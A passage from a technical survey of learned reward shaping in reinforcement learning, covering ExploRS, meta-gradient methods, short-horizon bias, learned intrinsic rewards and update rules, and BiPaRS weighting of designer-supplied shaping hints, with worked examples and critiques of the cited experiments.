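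Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), addressed this with a method called ExploRS. They add a third term to the training reward, a bonus for visiting states that the agent has rarely seen:

training reward = R(s, a) + ρ_φ(s, a) + B(s), with B(s) = c/√((c/B_max)² + n(s)).

Here n(s) is how many times the agent has visited state s so far. If there are too many states to count separately, n(s) counts visits to a group of similar states instead. B_max is the bonus for a state the agent has never visited, and c controls how fast the bonus fades. In the experiments both were 1, so the bonus was 1 for a new state, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99. The bonus gives the agent a reason to explore before it has found any task reward. Once the agent finds some, the learned reward can start to improve.

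ExploRS also removes the requirement that the agent be a policy gradient learner. LIRPG needs ∇ log π, which a Q-learning agent does not have. Devidze and colleagues derive the reward update for a simple imaginary learner instead, one with a separate logit for every state and action that takes a single policy gradient step and considers only immediate rewards. They also assume that the task gradient hardly changes during that step, so they evaluate it at the old policy and need no importance sampling. For each step of an episode, the resulting rule changes φ in proportion to

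π(a|s) × [G − V(s)] × ∇[ρ_φ(s, a) − Σ π(b|s)ρ_φ(s, b)],

where G is the task return from that step onward, V(s) is a critic's estimate of the average task return from s, and the sum runs over all actions b. If an action turned out better than average for the task, the rule raises its learned reward relative to the other actions in that state. It needs only action probabilities and recorded episodes, so the real agent can be of any kind.

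In the two-action task, the rule gives average changes of +0.125 and −0.125. These have the same direction as in LIRPG but are about twice as large, because the imaginary learner has a logit for each action. The differences between learned rewards can therefore keep growing here too. Devidze and colleagues limited the learned rewards more tightly than LIRPG does, to ±0.01 for Q-learning agents and ±0.1 for neural networks. For the neural agents, they also withheld the learned reward for the first 5,000 episodes, while the reward network was already training, so that its random starting values would not mislead the policy.

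Bahrpeyma describes another way to avoid differentiating through the learner. A second reinforcement learning agent watches the first, outputs the extra reward, and is trained to raise the first agent's task return.

### What the bonus and the learned reward each contribute

Devidze and colleagues support the combination with a theorem that gives the number of steps a simplified learner needs to find the optimal policy on a chain of cells. The agent starts with n₁ cells to its right and n₂ to its left, can leave the chain at either end, and earns a reward of 1 only for leaving on the right. The third column of the table lists the number of steps for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

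| Added to the task reward | Steps according to the theorem | With 20 and 40 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 2^(n₁−1) | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) | at least 524,288 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

With the bonus alone, the agent sweeps to one end of the chain and then to the other, and each visit to the right end propagates the goal's value back by one cell. It therefore needs 20 of these double sweeps. If it also has the learned reward, it only needs to reach the goal once, because the reward then marks the better action in every cell on the way.

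The two exponential figures are wrong for this chain, however, because the proof counts only one successful route of each length, and an agent that moves at random can take many. With 20 and 40 cells, a random walk ends at the right-hand exit about two-thirds of the time. Redoing the calculation gives about 11,700 steps with nothing added and about 1,200 with the learned reward alone, which is as good as the bonus alone. An exponential figure would be correct for a chain in which a single wrong step ends the attempt. The combination still needs far fewer steps, but the proof replaces the ExploRS update with an assumption that, after the first success, the learner receives a potential-based reward built from the returns on that route, which is close to the ideal potential for the corridor.

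### Chain, Room and LineK

The experiments used three navigation tasks, each with and without *distractors*, which are states that give a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 at the goal. Most of the experiments trained the agent with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method.

| Task | Goal | Distractor | Learners | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20 cells to the right, episodes of 40 steps | 15 cells to the left | REINFORCE and Q-learning, both with tables | 20 |
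| Room | Corner of a grid with four rooms, episodes of 30 steps | A cell in another room | REINFORCE with a table | 20 |
| LineK | Right end of a line, after fetching the correct one of 10 keys from the left end, episodes of 60 steps | The right end without the correct key | REINFORCE with a neural network | 30 |

Without distractors, ExploRS did better on Chain and LineK than the task reward, the bonus or the learned reward, each used alone. It also did better than an adaptation of LIRPG and a method based on SORS, a 2021 method by Memarian and colleagues that ranks past episodes by task return and learns a reward that agrees with the ranking. On Chain this held for both kinds of learner, except that the LIRPG adaptation does not apply to Q-learning. Room showed the same pattern with unchanged settings.

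The distractors most hurt the methods that learn a reward without an exploration bonus. On Chain, all of these methods could fail or settle on a poor policy. On LineK, they did worse than an agent with no extra reward, while ExploRS still did better. Chain shows how this can happen. An agent that moves at random for 40 steps reaches the goal cell in about one episode in 700, but reaches the distractor in about one in 60, so it usually finds the distractor first. Because its reward of 0.01 is better than the average return so far, the learned reward starts to favor going left, which makes the agent even less likely to find the goal. An exploration bonus counteracts this because it shrinks in the cells the agent keeps visiting and stays high on the other side.

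LineK has a similar trap. The agent starts about a third of the way along the line and can walk straight to the right end for 0.01 a step, but it must go left first to get the full reward. If it picks up a wrong key there, it cannot exchange it and can no longer get the full reward in that episode.

These results are weaker evidence about LIRPG than they appear, partly because Devidze and colleagues did not run the original algorithm. Their version uses the ExploRS update with an imaginary learner that looks ahead to the end of the episode instead of only at the immediate reward. On LineK, it looked ahead only for the first state of each episode, to save computation and reduce noise, so it was nearly identical to ExploRS without the bonus. The tasks are also much smaller than the Atari games on which LIRPG did well. Devidze's list of future work includes tests with continuous states and actions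 and an analysis of how quickly and stably agents converge under ExploRS.

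## What changes when the reward is optimized over a whole training run or many tasks?

LIRPG evaluates a change in the reward by the policy that a single further update produces. This is a poor test of exploration, which often lowers the task return before raising it. Suppose an agent trains for 100 episodes and updates its policy after each one. A nearby cell gives a reward of 0.2 per episode. A goal in the next room gives 1, but the agent has to fail ten times before it learns the way. A bonus that always sends the agent to the next room raises the total task reward over the 100 episodes from 20 to 90. But it lowers the task reward in the next episode from 0.2 to 0, so a one-update meta-gradient reduces the bonus. The agent may then stop going to the next room before its tenth attempt. If the designer instead adds up the task reward over several episodes, the bonus lowers the total when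 the sum covers 12 episodes or fewer and raises it when the sum covers 13 or more.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this kind of error and measured it for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. In their simplest test, an optimizer follows noisy gradients down a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 dimensions, some steep and some shallow. A small learning rate lowers the loss at once by damping the noise in the steep directions, but the optimizer hardly moves in the shallow ones. A schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead finished at a loss of 63.86. The best fixed setting finished at 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps reached 4.25.

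A horizon of 100 steps was still too short. Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the loss under the schedule fitted with the 100-step horizon was more than 1,000 times the loss under the one fitted with the 20,000-step horizon.

In the bowl-shaped problem, the bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or if all directions are equally steep. The two-room example has no noise, and its bias arises instead because the payoff comes late. Wu and colleagues did not study rewards or exploration, so their numbers don't measure how large the effect is in those settings. But their mechanism could also affect learned rewards, since a learned reward can act as a change in step size, as it did in the two-action task.

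One-update lookahead is still common. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as the usual choice for methods that tune themselves within a single lifetime, but cites work in which several updates did better. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it, though its agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not explore, so the short lookahead cannot undervalue exploration.

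Programs cut the chain of updates short partly to save memory and time. Differentiating through T updates normally requires storing the intermediate results of all T, so memory use grows in proportion to T. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganized the calculation without changing its result, which cut memory use by more than a factor of ten and running time by up to 25%. Programs also shorten the chain because gradients can explode or vanish along it, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that shortening it biases the result.

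### The lifetime return and its value function

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues keep the lookahead short and add an estimate of everything that comes after it. Their learned reward comes from a recurrent network, which has a memory of the states, actions, task rewards and episode endings in the agent's life so far. It can therefore reward the first visit to a cell and not the tenth. The agent trains on this reward alone, and the reward parameters φ follow the average of

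G_t × ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) × dθ/dφ.

This looks like LIRPG's meta-gradient, but G_t now counts task reward until the end of the lifetime instead of the end of the episode, and dθ/dφ runs through several policy updates. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. A second recurrent network, the *lifetime value function* V, therefore estimates the task reward still to come after n steps:

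G_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n} + γⁿV(history up to step t+n).

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random and give the agent a random policy.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps and take a policy gradient step on the learned reward. Do this five times.
3. Differentiate through those five updates to change φ, using V for the rest of the lifetime.
4. Move V towards the task rewards just observed plus its own later estimate.
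5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lifetime ends, then start again with a new task and a new policy.

In the two-room example, a five-update lookahead without V would still reject the bonus, because the agent earns 0 with it and 1 without it. But after five failures, an agent that keeps going can still earn 90, while an agent that stays by the nearby cell can earn only 19 more. If V estimates these later rewards accurately, adding them brings the totals to 90 with the bonus and 20 without it. V can learn these estimates only if some agents in earlier lifetimes kept going long enough to succeed.

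The experiments used an outer discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the objective included rewards from later episodes but gave most weight to nearby ones. A task reward 500 steps ahead counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, and some lifetimes could last 20,000 steps or more.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each of four environments and then used it to train new agents from scratch.

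| Environment | What the agent faces | Lifetime | Pattern in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Four rooms and an invisible goal, which moves only between lifetimes | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps | Favors unvisited cells until the agent finds the goal, then favors the goal |
| Random ABC | Three objects with values redrawn each lifetime: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps | Favors trying A and C, then the better one; penalizes B |
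| Key-Box | The same three prizes in boxes that need a key, with all positions redrawn each episode | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | Favors fetching the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap every 250 episodes; B is worth −0.5 | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps | Penalizes the agent's current choice shortly before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the longer objective matters. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so trying A lowers the expected reward for that episode by 0.25. But the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average, so an agent that tries both and then sticks with the better one earns about 19.3 on average over its lifetime, compared with 12.5 for always taking C. Agents with the learned reward came close to this strategy. They came close to the same kind of strategy in Key-Box, where agents trained on the task reward never learned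 to open a box.

In Non-stationary ABC, the penalty before a swap made the policy more random, so the agent switched to the other object sooner. For those few episodes, the learned reward discouraged the behaviour that was then best for the task, which improved the agent's performance over its lifetime.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the method's memory of the lifetime, performance dropped sharply. Replacing the lifetime return with the ordinary episode return hurt performance in every environment except Empty Rooms. In the other three, the agent has to end some episodes with a poor reward to find out what an object is worth, and the episode return includes that poor reward but not the benefit in later episodes.

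The comparison with the task reward and hand-designed exploration bonuses was uneven, because only the learned reward drew on experience from earlier lifetimes. In Random ABC, the published settings imply that the reward network was trained on about 256 million steps (200,000 reward updates, each with five policy updates of four steps in 64 parallel lifetimes), while a new agent lives for at most 500. RL², a recurrent policy trained across many lifetimes that adapts through its memory, is a fairer comparison. It did better than the learned reward, mainly because it could already navigate in the first episode, whereas an agent with a learned reward starts from a random policy. The learned reward did better than MAML, which learns good starting parameters for a policy.

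### New actions and new learners

Learned rewards did have an advantage when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward network in Random ABC using actor-critic agents with four moves, then gave it to agents with reversed controls, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and Q-learning agents. It remained useful in all three cases. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls, and their policies cannot be used with extra actions.

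Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on how the state changes rather than on which action the agent took. They describe the reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. The tests support this, but only in a 5×5 room with three objects.

### Tuning how the agent counts rewards

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, left the reward as it was and tuned the way the agent adds it up. Their agent learns from the return

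g_t = r_{t+1} + γ[(1 − λ)v(s_{t+1}) + λg_{t+1}],

where v is the critic's estimate of a state's value. Using such an estimate in place of later rewards is called *bootstrapping*. At λ = 0, the agent relies on the estimate after one step, and at λ = 1 it uses only observed rewards. The method updates the policy with the current γ and λ, scores the new policy on different experience with a fixed discount γ′, and follows the meta-gradient for γ and λ. In their experiments on Atari games, it looked one update ahead.

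Changing the discount is closely related to changing the reward. With λ = 0, the return can be rewritten as

r + γv(s′) = [r − (γ′ − γ)v(s′)] + γ′v(s′).

Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 is equivalent to keeping it at 0.99 and subtracting 0.04 times the value of the next state from each reward. This implicit training reward changes whenever the critic does, and it can change which policy is optimal, for example by making a small nearby reward preferable to a large distant one. Changing the bootstrapping parameter λ is safer because, if the critic is exactly right about the current policy, every λ gives the same return on average. The choice of λ therefore matters only because of noise and the critic's errors.

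Xu and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience on many machines in parallel. The table gives the median score after 200 million frames as a percentage of human performance. Episodes began either from positions taken from human play or after a random number of idle moves.

| Tuned during training | Human positions, discount 0.99 | Human positions, 0.995 | Idle moves, 0.99 | Idle moves, 0.995 |
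|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4 | 211.9 | 191.8 | 257.1 |
| λ | 156.6 | 214.2 | 185.5 | 246.5 |
| γ | 233.2 | 267.9 | 280.9 | 275.5 |
| Both | 221.6 | 292.9 | 242.6 | 287.6 |

For the rows that tune γ, the column headings give γ′. Raising the fixed discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 lifts the first score from 144.4 to 211.9, which is much of the gain over the original agent. Compared with that stronger baseline, tuning γ adds 26% when starting from human positions and only 7% when starting after idle moves.

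Xu and colleagues gave the current discount γ to the policy and the critic as an extra input, because estimates made under an old discount become wrong when it changes. Without that input, the score fell from 267.9 to 183, which is worse than not tuning at all. This result is also relevant to any training reward that changes while the agent learns, and Xu and colleagues point out that LIRPG has no such input.

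### Learning a reward without differentiating through the learner

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, avoided the meta-gradient by having a second reinforcement learning agent choose the rewards, as in the approach that Bahrpeyma describes. Their second agent is a recurrent network that draws each reward from a normal distribution. If the learner tends to do better on the task after a higher reward at a given point, PPO shifts the distribution upwards there. The learner's updates are part of the second agent's environment, so the method works with any learner, and its memory use does not depend on how the learner updates its policy. The drawback is a noisier signal, because the second agent has to learn by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate.

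The experiments used MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent could not see the goal position and had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. It updated its policy after every four episodes, so each lifetime had only two rounds of learning. New agents saw only a sparse reward, which was between 0.3 and 1 for success, depending on how quickly it came, and −0.2 for an episode without success. However, the researchers used MetaWorld's dense, hand-designed rewards to score the reward network while training it.

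They first trained and tested within one type of task at a time (reaching a point, closing a door or pressing a button), with 50 variations for training and 50 new ones for testing. On all three, PPO agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than PPO agents trained directly on the dense reward. Agents trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. Success was as high on the new variations as on the old ones, so the network had not just memorized goal positions. Learning the reward again took a lot of experience, since each update of the reward network used 30 lifetimes, or at least 120,000 steps. They also trained only three reward networks per benchmark and did not compare their method with meta-gradients.

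Transfer to new types of task was much weaker. On ML10, the network was trained on ten types of task, such as opening a window and sweeping a puck off a table, and tested on five others. The learned reward still improved random policies on those five, but success rates were considerably lower than on the training types.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a similar system, which trains a reward proposer on the validation performance of the policies that its rewards produce. As the proposer trained, the average policy improved on both validation and test problems, for household tasks in a text environment and for two sets of mathematics problems.

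### Learning the whole update rule

A network can learn the rest of the update as well as the reward or the discount. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the return with a neural network that is trained during a single lifetime and outputs the target for each update. In the same year, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a method that learns an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. The learned rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

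*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a *Nature* paper, describes a much larger version called DiscoRL. Each agent outputs a policy and a set of predictions with no predefined meaning. A shared "meta-network" sets the targets for both. A meta-gradient from a large population of agents, each in its own environment, improves the meta-network. The researchers then freeze it and use it to train new agents.

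One rule, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two other suites, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and also worked in games they were not trained on, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. Training on more varied environments produced better rules.

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. Disco57 reached its best result after about 34 billion steps of experience. Gaspard also tested Disco103 on small networks that trained for 4 million steps, using two control tasks and four Atari games, with the games read from the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning from the 2010s, scored higher on four of the six. On *Breakout*, DQN averaged 9.2 and Disco103 averaged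 1.6. These conditions were far from those in which the rule was discovered, where agents saw images and trained for 20 to 200 million steps, so the test is weak evidence about DiscoRL at full scale. But it suggests that a rule optimized for long training runs may not be the fastest in short ones.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, found a similar pattern when they used Disco103 to train teams on a navigation task. Disco103 performed worse than a multi-agent version of PPO after about 130,000 steps but better after a million.

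### Reward or update rule?

A learned update rule has more freedom than a learned reward because it sets the policy's targets directly, while a reward acts only through the learner's existing formula. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, Pappalardo and colleagues used their method to learn an advantage function, which scores each action directly and so bypasses part of the learner's calculation. The advantage function did somewhat better than the learned reward, but the difference was statistically significant only on the button-pressing task and the ML10 training tasks.

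Learned rewards can handle new action spaces, which distinguished them from RL² and MAML, but this ability is no longer unique to them. DiscoRL's rule also works for agents with different observations and numbers of actions.

However, these rules and rewards store different knowledge. LPG's rule receives rewards, episode endings, the discount factor, action probabilities and the agent's own predictions, and according to Gaspard, DiscoRL's rule takes similar inputs. Neither rule receives the state itself. This helps them transfer to unfamiliar games, but it means they cannot record that a particular key opens the boxes, which the learned reward in Key-Box captured. Across closely related tasks, a learned reward can give a new agent this information before the agent has found any task reward.

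A learned reward also suits a designer who cannot change the learner's update rule, as with the human learners in Devidze's examples, or who expects to replace the learning algorithm later. Otherwise, a designer who controls the learner and wants only speed has little reason to change the reward alone if someone else has already discovered an update rule.

Interpretability is not a clear reason to choose learned rewards over learned algorithms. Goldie and colleagues rate learned algorithms that are neural networks as almost completely uninterpretable, but a recurrent reward network that depends on an agent's whole history is hardly easier to interpret.

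## How can an agent learn where to trust a human-supplied shaping reward?

The learned rewards described so far start from random parameters, but a designer often already knows something useful about the task. Someone who wants a cart to balance a pole knows roughly which way to push the cart and can express this as a shaping reward, but that reward may be too large, or right in some situations and wrong in others. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the shaping reward as given and had the agent learn how much weight to put on it.

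### A weight for every state and action

Their method, BiPaRS (for "bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping", pronounced "bypass"), trains the agent on

r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) f(s, a),

where r is the task reward, f is the designer's hint, and z_φ is a weight that a small neural network with parameters φ computes for each state and action. A weight of 1 takes the hint at face value, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The outer problem is to choose φ so that the policy trained on this combined reward earns as much task reward as possible. BiPaRS has no theorem that preserves the optimal policies, as Bahrpeyma notes, so the outer problem is the only safeguard against a misleading hint.

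Hu and colleagues proved that the gradient for the outer problem is

∇_φ J = 𝔼[Q(s, a) ∇_φ log π(a|s)],

where Q(s, a) is the expected task return after action a in state s, and the average runs over the states and actions the agent meets under its current policy. This has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, except that the derivative is with respect to the weight parameters φ instead of the policy parameters θ. It raises a weight if a higher weight would make the agent more likely to take actions with a high task return.

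The theorem assumes that the derivative of log π with respect to φ exists, but doesn't show how to compute it. The policy network contains θ and not φ, so differentiating the network directly doesn't give this derivative, because the weights affect the policy only through training.

### Three approximations

*Explicit mapping* feeds the weights into the policy network as an extra input, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their reward parameters. The missing derivative is then the policy's sensitivity to that input times the derivative of the weight network. This takes little computation, which grows in proportion to the number of weight parameters, m. But it leaves out how training under different weights would change θ, the main way a reward affects an agent. The policy must also have learned a sensible response to the input, which is difficult if the weights hardly vary during training.

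*Meta-gradient learning* is LIRPG's one-update calculation, which treats the previous policy as a constant, with z_φ f in place of the learned reward:

dθ′/dφ ≈ α Σ ∇ log π(a_i|s_i) Σ γᵗ f(s_t, a_t) ∇z_φ(s_t, a_t).

The outer sum runs over the N samples in the batch and the inner one over the steps that follow each sample. Because f multiplies every term, a weight has no effect where the designer gave no hint, so the agent can correct the designer's advice but can't add its own. Computing this directly requires an n × m table for each sample, where n is the number of policy parameters. Hu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the factors in a different order, which reduces the complexity to N(n + m). They also score each new policy on a fresh batch of experience, which avoids the distortion LIRPG introduces by using one episode twice.

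*Incremental meta-gradient learning* drops the assumption that the old policy is a constant. It keeps a running table h, an estimate of dθ/dφ over all updates so far, and changes it at each update to

h′ = (I + α Σ Q̃ ∇² log π) h + α Σ ∇ log π ∇_φ Q̃,

where I is the identity matrix and Q̃ is the expected return under the combined reward. The second term is the one-update meta-gradient, and the first carries the effect of earlier updates forward. Even this version leaves something out. It treats the experience in each batch as fixed, although different weights would have sent the agent to different places, so it can miss the benefit of a hint that helps the agent explore.

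The matrix of second derivatives, ∇² log π, takes the most computation because it has 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters. Hu and colleagues give the computational complexity as N n³. This was too much for a simulated humanoid robot, so they shrank the policy network from three layers of 64 units to two layers of 32 and left out the second-derivative term. Later work addresses the problem in other ways. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm needs no second derivatives, and they list reward shaping among its applications. A method called BARFI uses the implicit gradient at convergence instead of following the updates.

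### How a weight turns negative

An agent can learn to discount a bad hint in the two-action task used earlier for LIRPG, where only the good action earns the task reward of 1. Suppose a mistaken designer adds a hint of 2 for the bad action, scaled by a single weight z that starts at 1, so that the training reward favors the bad action by 1. With all step sizes at 1, the probability of the good action falls from 0.5 to 0.34 over the first five rounds. Meanwhile, the meta-gradient lowers z, because a smaller weight would have produced a better policy. After five rounds z is below 0.5, so the training reward favors the good action. After ten rounds z is negative, and it eventually levels off near −0.7.

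With a step size of 0.1 for the weight, the agent doesn't recover. The policy comes to choose the bad action almost every time while z is still about 0.9. Small changes in the reward then hardly affect the policy, so the meta-gradient vanishes. To correct a bad hint, the agent has to lower the weight enough before the policy settles on the bad action.

The sign of the final weight is informative here, but its magnitude depends mostly on the step size, as it did for LIRPG's learned rewards.

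### Balancing a pole with good, bad and random hints

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The task reward was −1 when the pole fell, which ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The hint was a reward of 0.1 for pushing towards the side the pole was leaning towards. Every weight started at 1. Each agent trained with PPO for 1.2 million steps, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs. They tested a "discrete" version with two possible actions and a "continuous" version in which the agent chose the force.

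They then tried a harmful hint instead, which gave a penalty of 0.1 for actions that brought the pole closer to upright, and also tried random hints between −1 and 1. The table shows roughly how many steps the agents kept the pole up.

| Hint | Actions | PPO without a hint | Hint at full weight | BiPaRS, explicit mapping | BiPaRS, both meta-gradient versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Discrete | 170 | almost 200 | almost 200 | almost 200 |
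| Harmful | Continuous | 180 | low throughout | 130 | 180 |
| Random | Continuous | 180 | below 170 | 170 | below 170 |
| Random | Discrete | 170 | below 150 | 150 | 150 |

When the hint was helpful, BiPaRS had no clear advantage over simply adding it to the task reward. In the continuous task, the average weight on the hint rose from 1 to about 1.5 with the one-update meta-gradient and 1.8 with the incremental version. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithms identified the hint as useful. As in the two-action task, the direction of the change supports that interpretation, but its size could reflect little more than the step size.

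With the harmful hint, the weights turned negative and the two meta-gradient versions did about as well as PPO without a hint. In the discrete task they did better than PPO, which means the agents had made the harmful hint useful. This hint was about the easiest kind to repair, because it was nearly the exact opposite of the helpful one and reversing its sign was enough to correct it. Random hints can't be fixed that way, and in the discrete task an agent that ignored them would have kept the pole up for about 20 steps longer than any version of BiPaRS.

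The researchers chose the weight network's learning rate based on whether the shaping reward was helpful. They used 0.00001 for the helpful one and 0.0005, 50 times higher, for the harmful and random ones, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know whether a shaping reward is helpful can't choose the rate this way, and these tests don't show whether a single rate would have worked for all three.

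In another test, new agents trained with the harmful shaping reward, using fixed weights that earlier agents had learned for it. They learned much faster than the earlier agents and ended up with better policies than PPO without the shaping reward. The learned weights can therefore help in later runs, although a fair count of the training experience would include the run that produced them.

Cartpole is an easy test in one respect. Although Hu and colleagues call its task reward sparse, an untrained agent drops the pole in almost every episode and so receives some task reward from the start. In a task like the corridor, BiPaRS would behave like ordinary shaping until the agent first succeeded, because the weights would stay near 1. This is an advantage over LIRPG if the shaping reward leads the agent towards the goal, but a bad shaping reward could keep the agent from ever finding it.

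### A hint that conflicts with the task

The harder tasks used five simulated robots in MuJoCo and a hint that rewarded gentle movement. The hint was positive when the average torque on the robot's joints was below 0.25 and negative above that, and it was scaled to be about as large as the task reward. It came from work on safety constraints, but here only the task reward counted, and a robot that avoids using force may well walk badly. The weights could range from −1 to 1. Each method had 10 runs of 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d.

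The result was clearest on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the two meta-gradient versions did far better than the methods that used the hint in full, and explicit mapping came in between. The torque curves for the meta-gradient versions were V-shaped because the agents first followed the hint and reduced their torque, then later increased it. On Walker2d torque also rose, while on Swimmer and HalfCheetah it fell more slowly than with the hint at full weight.

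Hu and colleagues concede that the scores may fall short of the best results of the time, because the hint makes the tasks harder. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can limit the damage from a conflicting hint, but not that the agent benefited from it.

### One weight or many?

All the cartpole hints except the random one were equally good or bad everywhere, so the agent did not need a separate weight for each state. Hu and colleagues checked this by replacing the weight network with a single number. In the continuous task, the agent learned faster and reached better results with the single weight than with any other method, whether the hint was helpful or harmful. The central idea of BiPaRS, a weight that depends on the state and action, was therefore a handicap in the experiments that best showed that BiPaRS can judge a hint.

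A likely reason is that when there is only one weight, every step the agent takes helps to estimate it. A weight network has to learn from the same data how the weight should differ between states, and noise in the returns can cause it to learn differences that don't exist.

The researchers then tested a hint that rewarded correcting the pole when it leaned right and penalized correcting it when it leaned left, so no single weight could be right for both. BiPaRS now did best, and the single weight lost its advantage. The weights that explicit mapping had learned for 100 states varied widely with both the angle of the pole and the position of the cart. They had to vary with the angle, since it determined whether the hint was good. The position didn't affect that, so the variation with position might be noise, or it might reflect a greater need for good advice near the end of the track.

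State-dependent weights are therefore worth using only if the hint's quality varies between states, and the pattern is regular enough for a network to learn from the available task reward. A designer who has one simple hint and doubts its size or even its sign would do better with a single weight. A designer who suspects that the hint fails in particular situations could split it into separate hints, each with its own weight. In the half-good, half-bad test, separate hints for left and right leans would have needed only two weights, and the formula for BiPaRS already allows several hints. The weight network makes most sense when the designer can't guess where the hint will fail.

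### Choosing among several hints

Earlier methods also combined several rewards, but usually assumed that all of them were sound. In *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (Brys, Nowé and colleagues, 2014), the agent learned a separate set of action values for each reward. In every state, a statistical test picked the reward whose values most clearly separated the best action from the worst, and the agent acted on those values. The method needs no weights and works even if the rewards have very different scales.

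The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic lights with two closely related rewards, one for short delays and one for the number of cars getting through. Over 100 runs, the total delay during learning was 3.8% lower than with the delay reward alone and 1.1% lower than with a hand-tuned weighted sum. The gain over the weighted sum is small, but the method needed no tuning. It relies on the rewards having the same optimal policies, as they do if each is the task reward plus potential-based shaping, because an agent can be very confident in the values it learned from a harmful shaping reward.

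*Automatic Successive Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Auxiliary Rewards* (Fu, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ASR, a method that reweights the rewards at every policy update. ASR chooses the mix expected to improve the policy most or, in one version, to change its parameters most. It measures improvement on the mixed reward rather than the task reward, so it too is safe only because every auxiliary reward is potential-based. ASR learned faster than a fixed mix on three classic control problems and two video games. However, the published curves average only the best two of five runs, so they give little evidence of how reliably it does so.

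An exploration bonus, like a shaping reward, has to be given the right weight, since it helps on hard exploration problems and distracts the agent on easy ones. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) tunes one overall weight on the bonus during training, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it when it doesn't.

### Weights learned during training since 2025

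Recent methods mostly avoid differentiating through the learner. *Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent as a teacher for a robot. The teacher observes the recent history of weights and rewards, sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward, and receives the robot's task reward as its own. The robot had auxiliary rewards for factors such as progress, speed and tilt, with three rewards for driving through narrow spaces and four for driving over rough terrain.

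| Simulated task | Fixed weights from experts | Random weights | Learned weights | Speed of learning compared with expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spaces | 80.3% success | 76.2% | 82.7% | About 35% faster to 80% success |
| Rough terrain | 34.4% success | 12.2% | 76.7% | About 3 times as fast |

The difference in narrow spaces is only slightly larger than the spread between runs. On rough terrain the difference is large, even though the expert baseline is uncertain (according to the paper's text, it peaked at only about 20% during training). On a real vehicle, the policy with learned weights completed all 5 trials, while the policy with expert weights completed 2 of 5. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the two policies were equally good.

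The test with random weights rules out the idea that any change in the weights helps. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with the best fixed weights, so the gain might come from a better average mix rather than from changing the mix over time. Although the method is named after training wheels, it never phased out the shaping rewards. On rough terrain, the weight on progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32, while those on speed and on avoiding stalls rose to 0.65.

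*A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) also has a separate agent choose a few overall weights, which stay fixed for a stretch of training. According to the paper, this lets the designer use any learning algorithm but gives coarser control than state-dependent weights.

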